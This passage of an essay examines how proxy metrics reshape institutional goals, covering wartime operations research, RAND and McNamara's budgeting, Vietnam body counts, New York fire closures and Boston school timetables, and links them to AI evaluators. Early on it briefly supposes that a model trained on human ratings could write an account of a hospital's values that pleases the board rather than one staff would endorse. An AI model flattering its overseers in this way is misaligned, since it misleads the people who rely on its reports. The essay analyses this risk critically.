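Institutions often repair bad metrics. YouTube's recommendation system first maximized clicks, and the company later changed it to learn from viewers' feedback. Christiano accepts that people will manage such repairs for some time. In a November 2026 interview, summarized in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he expected better graders to help for the next few generations of AI models.

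But a better metric doesn't necessarily bring back the value that the old one displaced. The electricity companies that attacked the Corps of Engineers correctly pointed out that its figures ignored how demand for power varies over the day. Answering them required a more detailed calculation, which still left out anything that neither side could count. Similarly, weighting a hospital's waiting times by illness doesn't improve how its doctors explain a diagnosis. Better metrics work better against substitution than against redefinition.

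Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a broader objection to *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Both include feedback that worsens the damage but omit feedback that would slow it. In both, society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas people have historically interpreted new technologies for themselves, organized against them and sometimes changed their course.

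Jedlička's argument is a strong reason to doubt that the drift would be smooth. Bus passengers who lose their stop know it and can complain, and a council that wants their votes may listen. Opposition is less likely where nobody can see the loss, as when a laboratory never begins a study that would have helped people with a rare disease. Jedlička also lists lock-in among the social processes that could shape the future, so his argument makes the outcome less predictable but doesn't show that the opposition would win.

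AI may also help people state and defend values that nobody has measured. A nurse who is uneasy about how families hear bad news could ask a language model to go through a thousand letters from patients, find the common complaints and help write a case for the board. Numbers have had an advantage partly because they make decisions easy to justify. If a good written argument becomes nearly as easy to produce, institutions have less reason to rely on numbers.

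Christiano's distinction between persuading people and helping them find out what is true suggests a difficulty for the objection. Developers train models partly on human ratings, so a model may write an account of the hospital's values that the board likes instead of one that the staff would endorse after careful thought. But nurses can compare a description of good care with patients they remember, which is much easier than checking a complicated plan for the whole hospital. The objection is therefore strongest when people who know the work read what the model writes and can correct it. It is weaker if managers have an AI judge turn the letters into another score.

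### What would count as evidence

Mission statements are weak evidence of whether application capture has occurred, because it leaves them unchanged. Budgets, appointments and responses to complaints are more useful. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people still have over the economy, culture and government, which could give early warning if that influence declines. But those measures would be proxies too, and governments could learn to raise their scores without giving people any more influence.

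For an institution that uses automated discovery, these observations would help to test the argument:

| What to observe | For redefinition | Against redefinition |
|---|---|---|
| Managers stop rewarding a score | Staff keep pursuing it and can't say what else it was for | Staff return to the goals they had neglected |
| The score improves but the people it should help complain | Managers treat the complaints as irrelevant | Managers change the evaluator or reject its result |
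| Old and new staff describe good work | New staff describe only what the evaluator counts | Both groups mention the same unmeasured goals |
| The tool saves staff time | The time goes to more scored work without any discussion of other needs | Staff discuss what they have neglected and move time to it if they think it matters more |
| Staff find a fault in an evaluator | Repairs take longer as the institution automates more work | Repairs stay quick or become quicker |

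The most direct test of Christiano's last step is how quickly institutions repair faults in their evaluators. An institution could record when someone first reported a fault and when the evaluator changed. It would also need to record complaints that led to no change, because otherwise an institution that had stopped recognizing faults would appear to repair them all quickly. Testing Porter's explanation would require comparing institutions that face suspicious outsiders with similar ones that don't. If both adopted scored search equally readily, distrust would probably not be the main reason for adopting it, although staff in either kind could still come to treat the score as the goal.

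## Operations research in war and defence planning

Early in the Second World War, British officials argued for nearly a year about whether antiaircraft guns on merchant ships were worth their cost. Enemy aircraft were badly damaging ships in the Mediterranean, but guns and crews were expensive and needed in many other places. The guns also seemed useless, because gunners shot down the attacking plane in only about 4% of attacks.

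Morse and Kimball describe how analysts ended the argument over the guns. Because the guns were there to protect the ships, the analysts stopped counting planes shot down and compared ships that fired with ships that didn't. In low-level attacks, 8% of bombs hit when the ship was firing and 13% when it wasn't. The attackers sank 10% of the ships that fired and 25% of those that didn't. The guns would pay for themselves if they cut the risk of sinking by more than half, and these figures suggested that they did. But a crew caught by surprise may have had no time to fire, and its ship was probably easier to hit, so the comparison may overstate the guns' effect.

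Officials had judged the ships' anti-aircraft guns by the number of planes shot down, which was a proxy for keeping ships safe. The analysts could correct this without much trouble because everyone agreed on what the guns were for, and sunk ships are as easy to count as downed planes. The guns also made crews feel safer. Nobody had quantified this benefit, but leaving it out did no harm because it was another reason to keep the guns.

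Counting ships saved also let the analysts compare very different uses of aircraft. Morse and Kimball give these estimates for the seas around Britain in the second half of 1942:

| Use of aircraft | Ships saved per 100 flights |
|---|---|
| Escorting only convoys under threat | about 30 |
| Hunting submarines in the Bay of Biscay | 4 to 5 |
| Escorting all convoys | about 3 |
| Bombing submarine bases | about 1 |

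The reports on the bombing showed that it damaged the bases, but not that the same number of flights could have saved more ships elsewhere. Morse and Kimball add that bombers unsuitable for escorting convoys could still attack the bases between other missions.

### When the goal itself is in dispute

After the war the US Air Force set up RAND, a research organization in California, to study how new technology would affect its weapons. The economist Charles Hitch worked there on problems harder than the wartime ones, only partly because they needed more computing.

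Hitch (1955), in *An Appreciation of Systems Analysis*, uses the example of choosing a formation for bombers over Germany. The planes, bombs, targets and enemy defences were all fixed, and the aim was to destroy the targets while losing as few planes as possible. Someone planning an air force for ten years ahead can take none of this for granted. Ten decisions with only four options each give more than a million combinations. The planner also doesn't know what kind of war the force will fight. The best air force for a nuclear war is not the best one for small wars, and Hitch said there was no clear, usable statement of national objectives to help decide how much each kind of war mattered.

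Analysts began to call this broader work systems analysis. Alain Enthoven, another RAND economist, explained how it differs from operations research in a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Solving defense problems with Sophomore economics* (2019). Operations research takes the objectives as given and calculates the best way to reach them, while systems analysis also examines other possible objectives and what each would imply. Analysts could not establish the objectives just by asking the client. *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design* (1958), a RAND paper, notes that the Air Force's stated objectives for its B-36 bomber were numerous, changed rapidly and partly conflicted.

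Taking a broader view sometimes exposed a bad measure. The Air Force had armed some of its interceptors so that each had a 50% chance of destroying a bomber it met, which was much better than anything in the Second World War. But Hitch and his colleagues found that getting an interceptor into position to fire was so expensive that extra rockets would hardly change the total cost. They could make the defence almost 50% more effective, and their weight would reduce the plane's performance by only about 5%. Hitch thought some officers had already worked this out without formal analysis, but the Air Force didn't change its policy until RAND presented one.

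### Hitch's warnings

Hitch (1953) warned about badly chosen measures in *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems*, before systems analysis became influential. He complained that analysts usually settled on the first plausible objective that came to mind, or, if they thought of several, tried them all and compromised among the results. He wrote that calculating an answer with the wrong criterion amounts to answering the wrong question. He thought operations research could prove "worse than useless" to its new clients in government and industry without a better way to choose criteria.

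His RAND colleague Roland McKean explained the problem in a lecture the same year. *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research* (McKean, 1953) describes criteria as proxies for broader aims such as welfare or long-run profit. McKean told a story about a motorcycle policeman who judged his speed by how fast he was gaining on the car ahead. When the car suddenly sped away, the policeman thought his motorcycle had stopped and got off.

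Sub-optimization means choosing among a narrow set of options at some level below the top of an organization. Every large organization has to do this, because no one can compare all the possible uses of its money. But a department may do better by its own test while making the whole organization worse off. Suppose a firm can deliver a part by rail for $10 or by truck for $14, but the slower rail delivery loses the firm an average of $6 in profit from other orders. A manager who minimizes delivery costs will choose rail, which saves the department $4 but leaves the firm $2 worse off.

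Hitch recommended sub-optimizing only when a choice has few important effects elsewhere. He thought analysts could safely compare larger bombers with in-flight refuelling, two ways to reach distant targets, by the destruction each could achieve for a given budget. He didn't think that test was safe for choosing between home and overseas bases, because overseas bases also affected alliances and the rest of the Air Force. He called it an art to tell such cases apart. Anyone who writes an evaluator for an AI search also has to decide whether a choice can safely be judged by such a narrow test.

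Hitch (1960), in *On the Choice of Objectives in Systems Studies*, went further and denied any essential difference between means and ends. A bomber is a means of destroying a target, but destroying the target is itself a means of winning or preventing a war. Analysts therefore often had to question the objective they were given, and Hitch thought it a false hope that some authority would supply the right one. The merchant-ship analysts corrected their measure by questioning their objective in this way. But questioning objectives also gives analysts influence over what an institution is trying to do, and in 1961 Hitch and several colleagues gained a great deal of that influence.

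### Budgets by mission

Robert McNamara left the presidency of the Ford Motor Company in 1961 to become US Secretary of Defense. He put Hitch in charge of the department's finances, and Enthoven later led its systems analysis office. Until then, each service had largely planned its own forces within a nearly constant share of the budget. The Navy's missile submarines did much the same job as the Air Force's missiles, but they competed for money with the Navy's aircraft carriers. Enthoven and Rowen, two of the economists who joined McNamara's department, wrote in *Defense Planning and Organization* (1961) that they had come to think their own paper understated the harm done by rivalry between the services.

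Hitch introduced the Planning-Programming-Budgeting System, which worked roughly as follows:

1. In planning, military and civilian staff studied the threats the country might face and the forces it might need.
2. In programming, they grouped forces by mission instead of by service, so that bombers, land-based missiles and missile submarines all came under strategic nuclear forces. Analysts compared the cost and effectiveness of different combinations. McNamara then chose among them, and his decisions went into a plan that showed costs for five years.
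3. In budgeting, staff turned the first year of the plan into a request to Congress.

The services could propose changes to the plan, but according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cost/Effectiveness*, they had to send cost-effectiveness studies of perhaps four or five alternatives with each request, and often ended up with a weapon that wasn't their first choice.

McNamara thought analysts could calculate the need for strategic nuclear forces fairly precisely. These forces were meant to deter a Soviet attack. Nobody could measure deterrence, so the analysts estimated how much damage the United States could do in retaliation. Enthoven and his colleague K. Wayne Smith later published the figures in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). If 400 one-megaton warheads reached their targets, they would kill about 30% of the Soviet population and destroy about 76% of Soviet industry. Another 400 would raise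 the figures to only 39% and 77%. By 1968 McNamara's standard for deterrence was the ability to kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry.

Those percentages owed much to the shape of the damage curve, which made it hard to justify paying for more destruction. Nothing in the theory of deterrence implies them. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who was interested in this kind of reasoning, distinguished two kinds of efficiency in *PPBS* (1967). In "pure efficiency", someone else sets an objective and a technician finds the cheapest way to meet it. In "mixed efficiency", the analyst changes the objective to suit the available resources.

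Changing a goal because of its cost is often sensible. A family that wants a house by the sea may look inland after seeing the prices, without forgetting why it liked the sea. Wildavsky's complaint was mainly about who changes the goal. When analysts change it in the name of efficiency, a political choice can look technical, and the people who would have bargained over it may lose their say.

The nuclear standard doesn't seem to have caused a redefinition effect throughout the government, in which officials would have come to think that deterrence simply was a certain percentage of destruction. McNamara used the standard largely to decide how many weapons to buy and to resist requests for more. Military planners still had other goals for the weapons and continued to aim many of them at Soviet forces.

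President Johnson ordered most civilian agencies to adopt the budgeting system in 1965. Many had few trained analysts and no agreed measures of what they were trying to achieve, and the government dropped the requirement in 1971. The Pentagon kept its version, which suggests that the system was more useful, or at least easier to run, where analysts had already spent years studying the choices.

### Counting progress in Vietnam

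The Vietnam War had no front line whose movement could show who was winning. General William Westmoreland, the American commander until 1968, wanted to kill enemy soldiers faster than the other side could replace them. The number of enemy dead, or body count, therefore became a measure of progress, and officers knew that a high count could help their careers.

The retired general Douglas Kinnard later surveyed Army generals who had served in Vietnam and published the results in *The War Managers* (1977). Only 2% thought body counts were a valid way to measure progress, and 61% said units often inflated them. In one operation in the Mekong Delta, from December 1968 to May 1969, an American division reported killing 10,899 enemy fighters but captured only 748 weapons, about one for every fifteen dead. An Army inspector later estimated that between 5,000 and 7,000 of the casualties may have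 been civilians.

The body count led to severe substitution, because units could raise it by exaggerating or by counting dead civilians as enemy fighters, and neither brought victory closer. Kinnard's survey suggests that few of the generals had come to believe in the measure, though they answered after the war, when it was easier to disown. Many seem to have disliked the body count but kept reporting it, as one would expect from Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of rewarded effort.

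The body count came from a strategy of attrition and a way of rewarding officers, not from an optimization model, and some of McNamara's analysts used numbers to argue against the strategy. In a May 1967 memo, Enthoven's office told McNamara that the enemy started the shooting in more than 90% of company-sized firefights. If the enemy could decide when to fight, it could also limit its losses, and sending more American troops would not wear it down. Enthoven and Smith later argued that the war had suffered from too little systematic analysis. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but the memo shows that at least some Pentagon analysts understood why the main measure of success was misleading.

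The Hamlet Evaluation System, which began in 1967, was meant to measure something closer to the purpose of the war. Each month American advisers graded about 12,000 hamlets from A to E on 18 indicators, which covered local government and living conditions as well as security. Advisers were under pressure to report improvement because it would make them look effective. In a revised version in 1970, advisers answered more factual questions and a computer calculated the grades.

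By the early 1970s, the Hamlet Evaluation System rated more than 90% of the population as living in relatively secure hamlets. South Vietnam fell in 1975, but to a conventional invasion, so its fall doesn't show that the ratings were false. The system measured control of the countryside and was never meant to show whether the South Vietnamese army could survive without American support.

In *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (2018), the economists Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubín tested more directly how the grades affected the war. The revised system combined answers to 169 questions into a security score, which the computer rounded before planners saw it. Two hamlets with almost identical answers could therefore get different grades, and the one with the worse grade was more likely to be bombed. By comparing such hamlets, Dell and Querubín found that bombing increased communist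 political and military activity and weakened local government. Planners had used the security score to help choose targets for bombing that made hamlets less secure. They were wrong about what bombing would do, so honest reports and a more accurate score would not have prevented the harm.

In 1971 the pollster Daniel Yankelovich named this style of management the McNamara fallacy in an article for the business magazine *Sales Management*. He described four steps. People measure what is easy to measure, then ignore the rest or give it an arbitrary number. Next they assume that what they can't easily measure isn't important, and finally that it doesn't exist. The first step can be reasonable, but the later ones end in what amounts to a redefinition effect.

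Yankelovich measured people's attitudes for a living, so he did not oppose using numbers. His four steps are a warning about how managers can go wrong, but he didn't show that McNamara went through all of them. By 1967 McNamara had come to doubt that adding troops could win the war, despite the favourable counts he was receiving.

### How much was politics?

The best defence of McNamara's system is that the services had no better way to settle their disputes. In the War on the Rocks article *In Defense of Defense Analysis*, the RAND analysts John Speed Meyers and Jonathan Wong argue that without measures of military merit, budgets would depend on "parochial bargaining" and arbitrary shares. They also respond to the claim that McNamara's tools made the military less efficient, which was based on a book by Arnold Kanter. They say the book shows that the system could be maddeningly slow, but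 not that it reduced military effectiveness.

This is a fair criticism of the critics, though Meyers and Wong don't show that effectiveness rose either. No comparable defence department kept the old system, so there was nothing to compare the new one with. Hitch had made a more modest defence in 1955, pointing out that generals, committees and Congress had the same trouble with conflicting goals. A clever speech could hide the conflict as easily as a clever analysis. If that is right, a budget based on intuition would also have been biased, and some of the bias that critics found in systems analysis may have predated it.

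Meyers and Wong also say McNamara used the budgeting system to take power from the services, so it is easy to give his models too much credit or blame. According to the journalist David Halberstam, McNamara once told White House aides that 450 land-based missiles would be about as useful militarily as the 950 he was requesting. He asked for 950 because he thought it was the smallest number he could take to Congress without a disastrous fight. If the story is accurate, analysis helped him resist the much larger number the Air Force wanted, but for political reasons he still requested about twice as many missiles as the analysis supported.

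The Air Force's headquarters provides better evidence of a selection effect. *The Air Force and Operations Research* (Perry, 1969) comments on a history by I. B. Holley, who found that the headquarters analysts preferred problems they could quantify. British operations research had included the choice of strategy and the efficiency of military organizations, but the American headquarters group mostly studied narrower questions about how well equipment performed. Its first important contribution, in 1944, was to make bombing by B-17s and B-24s more effective, and its most recent as of 1969 was to do the same for B-52s over Vietnam.

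Holley thought that the group relied too much on mathematicians and neglected economics, sociology and history. Perry suspected that prudence was also a major reason. A study of bombing accuracy was unlikely to offend anyone, but a study of whether the Air Force had the right strategy could embarrass the officers the analysts worked for. Other analysts inside the Air Force did take on larger questions, and the service often used them to produce evidence against outside critics.

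RAND used similar methods and worked for the same Air Force, but by the early 1950s it had begun to study the doctrine and mix of forces that new weapons would require. Perry worked at RAND and may have flattered it, but if his account is broadly right, quantitative methods did not by themselves keep analysts away from larger questions. Independence from the officers concerned probably mattered more.

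Still, quantification gave the headquarters analysts a respectable way to avoid trouble, because they could always find another measurable problem that was useful to solve. Automated discovery can shorten such work from months to days, which would make it much easier to avoid trouble this way.

Historians have also challenged the idea that the early analysts naively trusted their models. In *Rational Action* (2015), William Thomas argues that wartime scientists and their successors mostly tried to examine and improve the reasoning that officers already used. The papers by Hitch and McKean support his argument, since both say more about what can go wrong with a criterion than about how to calculate with one. But Hitch's warnings could guide only people who read them and had reason to act on them, and later analysts could forget what the founders of their profession had understood.

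Russell Ackoff, who helped build operations research as an academic field in the United States and co-wrote one of its first textbooks, argued in *The Future of Operational Research Is Past* (1979) that managers face "messes", groups of problems that affect one another and keep changing. Operations researchers, he wrote, had become used to taking one problem out of the mess, modelling it mathematically and finding the best answer to the model. By the time they finished, the situation had often changed. Many companies had moved their operations researchers away from senior executives and given them narrower work.

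Ackoff placed much of the blame on universities, where people who had never practised operations research taught students to apply techniques to ready-made exercises. The students learned to look for problems that fitted the techniques. This is a selection effect, but it also looks like the clearest redefinition effect in the field's history. Operations research had begun as a way to help people make decisions, but many academics had come to define skill in it as skill in the mathematics.

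Ackoff relied mostly on his own experience, and he was promoting a different approach in which the people affected by a plan would help to design it. Many practitioners continued to do useful work for managers. But military politics can't easily explain what he described, since the military didn't stop universities from teaching students how to choose an objective. The more likely cause is that new theorems were easier to publish and exercises with one right answer were easier to mark.

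## Optimization in city services and infrastructure

In 1968 John Lindsay, the mayor of New York, hired RAND to bring systems analysis into city departments. The partnership became the New York City–RAND Institute, and its most successful project was with the fire department. *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science* (Green and Kolesar, 2004) is a history of that work, co-written by one of the institute's analysts. Fire alarms had nearly doubled, from 116,000 in 1963 to 227,000 in 1968, while the department's resources had hardly changed. Some companies, crews that each operate one engine or ladder truck, answered more than 8,000 alarms a year, or nearly one an hour.

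The analysts' first task was to improve the communications system, which still used telegraph bells from the days of horse-drawn engines. They soon decided that the larger questions were how many fire companies the city needed and where to put them. They went to fires, slept in firehouses and spent months cleaning up five years of alarm records that nobody had analysed. They still met the preference for mathematics that Ackoff later complained about. The journal *Management Science* rejected their method for relocating fire companies on busy nights because, one referee wrote, "it contains not a single lemma or theorem". The paper appeared elsewhere and won a major prize.

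### Response time as a proxy

A fire department exists mainly to save lives and property. The analysts compared plans by response time instead, because they could predict how long the nearest company would take to arrive but not how many people would die if a company moved.

*Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies* (Ignall and colleagues, 1975) presumes that faster responses would save lives and property "even though the magnitude of the effects is unknown" (quoted by Thomson, 2012, in the trade magazine *Fire Engineering*). By 1975, the city had already closed companies partly on the basis of response times.

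RAND's *Fire Severity and Response Distance* (1977) later provided a partial test of the proxy, using data on 115,000 building fires in New York from 1968 to 1970. It classed fires as serious if they had destroyed more than 15% of the building's contents. In nine of the ten cases examined, the share of fires that were already serious on arrival rose with the distance the first company had travelled. In wooden and other non-fireproof buildings, it rose by about 5% per mile. This supported the proxy, but the effect was modest. The study also measured severity only on arrival, so it couldn't show what happened when the second company was late or the crew was exhausted.

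Other cities had no better measure than response time. Swersey, Goldring and Geyer wrote in *Improving Fire Department Productivity* (1993), a study of New Haven, Connecticut, that attempts to value a minute of response time had not produced valid, general results. They found only one attempt to compare the importance of the first engine's arrival with that of the second. It gave the first engine twice the weight, based on interviews with a single New York fire officer.

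### The square-root law

Kolesar spent days in a room covered with maps of firehouses and wondered why no simple law gave the number the city needed. Edward Blum, who led the project, immediately answered that distance is the square root of area. They spent months developing and testing the idea. In *Square Root Laws for the Fire Engine Response Distances*, Kolesar and Blum (1973) checked it against theoretical models, simulations and real measurements.

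If *n* firehouses are spread over a district of area *A*, each covers an area of about *A*/*n*, and the typical distance across that patch grows with the square root of its area. The average distance to a fire is therefore roughly

D = c·√(A/n)

where *c* is a constant. A district needs four times as many firehouses to halve the distance.

Suppose two districts have equal areas, but one has 16 companies and the other has 4, each in its own firehouse. The city has to close one company. The first district has ten times as many fires:

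| | Busy district | Quiet district |
|---|---|---|
| Companies now | 16 | 4 |
| Average distance now | 0.50 miles | 1.00 miles |
| Average distance after losing one | 0.516 miles | 1.155 miles |
| Increase | 3.3% | 15.5% |
| Fires a year | 1,000 | 100 |
| Added distance over all fires | 16.4 miles | 15.5 miles |

A manager who compares average distances to fires will close a company in the busy district, where the average barely rises and stays about half that in the quiet district. If the manager instead adds up the extra distance over every fire, they will close one in the quiet district, because the total is slightly smaller there.

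The margin grows when the calculation accounts for companies already out on a call. *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Engine Travel Times* does this by subtracting the average number of busy companies from *n*. If, on average, 4 of the 16 companies in the busy district and 0.4 of the 4 in the quiet one are out, closing a company adds 25.7 miles in the busy district and 18.6 in the quiet one.

RAND developed the simpler "siting model" in 1975, and many cities later used it. The model assumes that every fire company is always available. That was reasonable in New Haven, where the busiest company was out 4.5% of the time and its calls averaged 18.5 minutes. With the same average, a New York company with 8,000 alarms a year would have been out about 28% of the time.

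The analysts also knew that a city might care about more than total distance. Rider (1976), in *A Parametric Model for the Allocation of Fire Companies in New York City*, gave managers a parameter they could adjust between minimizing average travel time across the city and equalizing the averages of different regions. In the example, dividing the 20 companies equally would give both districts the same average distance but raise the total distance to all fires from 600 miles to 696. One setting of Rider's parameter closely matched New York's existing placement of companies, so the model could quantify a balance that officials had previously struck by judgement.

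Even so, both extreme settings measured travel time. Equal travel times are one idea of fairness, but people who live where building fires are most common could reasonably prefer equal protection from losing their homes.

### The closures of 1972 and after

In November 1972 the city disbanded six of its 375 fire companies and permanently moved seven others. It also began sending fewer companies in the first response to alarms that were likely to be minor. Ignall and colleagues put the savings at more than $5 million a year and said the changes reduced the companies' workload and spread them more equitably. The fire project cost about $500,000 a year, less than the cost of a single company.

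Much larger changes followed. By 1974 the city was in a severe budget crisis, and the mayor's office asked for more closures. Green and Kolesar report that by 1978 the department had closed 24 company locations and permanently disbanded 10 of the companies. Deborah and Rodrick Wallace, the project's most persistent critics, counted 35 companies cut between 1972 and 1975. The counts cover different periods and probably different kinds of unit. The department also reduced crews on many of the remaining engines and ladder trucks.

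Most of the rise in costs had come from pay. In *An Analysis of New York City Fire Department Expenditures*, Rider and Jacobs (1975) found that wages made up over 95% of the budget from 1968 to 1974, while the number of companies stayed level. The analysts had noticed that the same number of companies was on duty around the clock, although alarms peaked in the evening, and they proposed several ways to match the number on duty to the number of alarms. The firefighters' union defeated all of these proposals. The union and some of the affected neighbourhoods also challenged the closures in court, but they lost, partly because the city could point to a strong analysis. This fits Porter's account of officials who use numbers against suspicious outsiders.

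Many of the disputed closures involved "second sections", extra companies the department had added to overworked firehouses in the late 1960s. Wolfe, in *The Fires...” by Joe Flood*, examines twelve of these companies whose removal the journalist Joe Flood had blamed for the destruction of poor neighbourhoods. Wolfe is related to the fire chief, John O'Hagan, and wrote to defend him, but her list is specific. Seven of the twelve closed, one in 1972 and six in 1974. The other five moved, four by three quarters of a mile or less.

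A second section, meaning a second fire company at the same address, helps because one crew can leave while the other is out and because both get some rest. Distance is a poor measure of these benefits, since the second company brings no building closer to a firehouse. The travel-time model allows for busy companies, so it includes the first benefit, but it leaves out the rest that crews get.

### What burned the Bronx

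Thomson quotes criticisms from Wallace and Wallace (1980), *Rand-HUD Fire Models*. The Wallaces argued that the analysts should have judged fire service by deaths, injuries and damage instead of calculated travel times, and that the analysts had checked their simple models only against a simulation. The Wallaces also said the cuts had badly weakened firefighting and set off an epidemic of fires. *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage* (2017), an excerpt from the Wallaces' 1998 book, describes fire and abandonment as contagious, with one empty or burnt building leading to others nearby.

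In *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models*, Chaiken, Ignall and colleagues (1980) replied that the Wallaces were repeating old allegations and had not addressed the paper they were supposedly criticizing, which barely mentioned New York. That may have been fair, but it leaves open whether the closures did harm. Green and Kolesar judge the project mainly by the money it saved and how widely cities adopted its models, neither of which measures the harm. They also say the city used the models to find the closures that would do the least damage, but this doesn't show how much damage the closures did. The complaint about simulation is weaker, since Kolesar and Blum had used real measurements too.

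The timing is evidence against the Wallaces' largest claim. Alarms had nearly doubled by 1968, and by 1969 landlords were abandoning buildings in the most crowded neighbourhoods. Wolfe calculates that the Bronx gained ten companies and lost five between 1965 and 1977. But several of the gains came in the late 1960s, so a neighbourhood could have more companies than in 1965 and still lose one when it needed it most. Fire deaths in the city peaked at 310 in 1970, when the department had the most firefighters, and fell to 245 in 1975, when it had about 2,800 fewer. Building fires in the Bronx fell by 28% between 1976 and 1978, though by then fewer buildings remained and many residents had left.

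Insurance is a competing explanation. From 1968 many states set up plans to insure property in neighbourhoods that private insurers had abandoned. Owners could often insure a building for more than it would sell for, which made neglect or even arson profitable. In *The Bronx Is Burning*, Ellen, Hartley and colleagues (2025) studied 26 large American cities. They measured how the gap between neighbourhoods that insurers had left and others in the same city changed after 1968, and compared that change between states with and without the plans. They estimate that the plans led to the loss of an average of 313 pre-war homes per affected census tract by 1990, about 30% of the tract's 1950 housing. New York's fire cuts can't easily explain an estimate drawn from so many cities.

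The share of New York fires that were arson is disputed. According to Wolfe, Flood put it below 7% even in the late 1970s, whereas a fire chief estimated in 1977 that 25–40% of building fires were deliberate and said marshals investigated only some of them. Even a fire that a landlord starts does more damage if the engine comes late, so insurance and closures could have worsened each other's effects.

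RAND's models probably did not cause the burning of the Bronx, which had begun before the closures and resembled what happened elsewhere. They did affect where the cuts fell. Wolfe stresses that RAND was "not in the room" when officials decided, but *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Company Travel Times* (RAND, 1974) describes recent changes as based partly on RAND's analysis. The city would have had to save money even without the models, so the harm they caused is the difference between the harm from these closures and the harm from the ones officials would have chosen instead. The models may even have reduced the harm. Estimating the difference would require comparing losses in neighbourhoods where a company closed with losses in similar neighbourhoods where none did.

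The institute's history may also show a selection effect. Its early police project studied minority recruitment, corruption and the effectiveness of criminal investigations, and did some work on emergency calls. The police stopped paying for it after a year. When the institute revived the project in 1974, it brought in analysts from the fire project, who built models of patrol cars and response delays. More than 40 American police departments later received one of these models. Green and Kolesar mostly blame personalities and police politics for the early failure, and the police also rejected several scored proposals. But other cities could reuse a model of patrol cars, unlike a study of corruption in New York.

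### The lists of 2003 and 2011

The fire department kept using the siting model, which helped Mayor Michael Bloomberg defend the closure of six firehouses in 2003. Green and Kolesar interviewed the staff who ran the model and found that none had a background in operations research. The model had originally weighted response times by how often fires occurred in each place, but at some point it lost this feature. Nobody understood the old code well enough to restore it, so the staff made rough corrections by hand.

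In the two-district example, leaving out the weights makes the closure in the quiet district look more than nine times as harmful as the one in the busy district. With the weights, the busy district's closure is slightly worse. The project's founders knew this, but their successors inherited the program with only part of the reasoning behind it.

Thomson, who had worked on performance measurement for the department, mapped the 2003 closures and 20 more that the department proposed in 2011. By her count, 21 of the 26 were in or next to the areas with the most fires and medical calls, although elsewhere in the article she says "at least 20". In neighbourhoods with many serious fires, 22% of residents were in poverty, compared with 14% elsewhere.

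She argues that when the city has money, it puts companies where fires are common, which makes response times there short. When money runs out, those short times make the companies look expendable. Closing them hardly changes the citywide average, so the department seems safe from criticism. New Haven's analysts had warned about this. Closing one engine company there would have added less than five seconds to the citywide average, but about 45 seconds in the area that depended on it.

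Thomson shows where the closures fell, but not how many deaths or lost homes they caused, and a district with many companies may still be the best place to cut if the remaining ones are close enough. Her account is most useful for explaining why the measure lasted. In 2008 the department asked her to find a way to report property losses. She proposed several methods and obtained five years of insurance payments for fires in all five boroughs, but the department never published the report or the data. Response time remained one of its three headline figures, alongside the number of fires and civilian deaths. Thomson is describing her own project, and insurance payments would have missed the losses of many tenants, who often had no cover. Still, the department kept the proxy even after it became easier to measure something closer to the goal. An agency that reports its losses gives the public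 a way to judge its closures. Google bears the cost itself if AI search produces a bad schedule for its own data centres, so it has more reason than the department does to find a fault in the measure.

In New Haven, analysts changed the question they were studying after the fire chief objected to their first answer. The city had asked in 1990 which fire company it could safely close, and the analysts recommended one. The chief proposed closing a medical unit instead, so they looked at medical calls, which their study had left out. There were about 16,000 of these a year, against fewer than 5,000 fire alarms. Medical crews were busy about 15% of the time and fire crews less than 4%, so the analysts suggested pairing them, with the medical technicians also serving as firefighters. The city adopted the plan in 1991, saved nearly 10% of its firefighting budget and improved medical response times,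 though fire protection became slightly weaker. The new question was also measurable, which made it easier to accept.

### Boston's school start times

Boston's public schools tried to include fairness in the calculation from the start. A school bus can serve several schools in a morning if they open at different times, so staggered hours save money, but they also mean some schools open very early. Doctors recommend later starts for teenagers, but many of Boston's high schools opened before 8 a.m., while some young children finished late in the afternoon.

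Choosing start times is difficult because the cost of one school's hours depends on the other schools' hours. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (*Optimizing schools' start time and bus routes*, 2019) first wrote a program to plan the bus routes. Running it for every timetable would have taken far too long, so they used it to build a faster way to estimate transport costs. A search could then try many timetables, and the district could see how much it would have to give up on one aim, such as later high school start times, to do better on another, such as cost or fairness between groups of pupils.

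The school committee unanimously approved a new policy on start times in December 2017, and the district published a timetable the next day. It would have changed the hours of most schools, and some primary schools would have opened at 7.15. Thousands of parents protested, and the superintendent withdrew the timetable within about two weeks.

The protests don't show that the timetable was unfair. Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, argued in *Wired* in 2018 that the old hours had favoured richer, whiter families and that the new ones would have shared the convenient times more evenly. Families who would lose a good time knew at once, while many of those who stood to gain may not have known it. But some of the objections concerned the real disruption of changing schedules, which a comparison of two finished timetables can miss. Parents had arranged jobs and childcare around the existing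 hours, and a child who moved from a 9.30 start to 7.15 would need new arrangements before and after school. A parent with fixed shifts could lose a job as a result, even if the average family was better off.

The district kept the bus-routing program, which had an uncontroversial score and had already removed 50 buses and saved about $5 million a year without changing when any school opened. The plan for new school hours, which tried to correct an old unfairness, failed. Better optimization made the unfairness easier to see and produced several ways to reduce it, but the district still needed permission to choose one. Families had not agreed to the weights, and most first saw how the weights affected them when the new hours were released.

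### California's traffic test

California replaced an established metric, though it took years. For decades, its cities judged the traffic effects of a proposed development largely by "level of service", a grade from A to F. At a junction with traffic lights, the grade depends on the average driver's wait, ranging from an A for up to 10 seconds to an F for more than 80. Under the state's environmental law, a development that pushed a junction below the local standard could need a costly study, and the developer might have to widen the road.

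Traffic delay was a bad proxy for environmental harm, though it is easy to measure and drivers dislike it. For example, 200 new flats in a city centre might generate 400 car trips a day, averaging 5 miles each. The wait at a busy junction nearby rises from 78 seconds to 82, and its grade falls from E to F. On farmland, 200 new houses might generate 1,800 trips a day, averaging 10 miles each. The wait at the nearest junction rises from 12 seconds to 18, and its grade stays at B. The flats fail the test with 2,000 extra miles of driving a day, while the houses pass with 18,000. Widening the junction near the flats may then encourage more people to drive.

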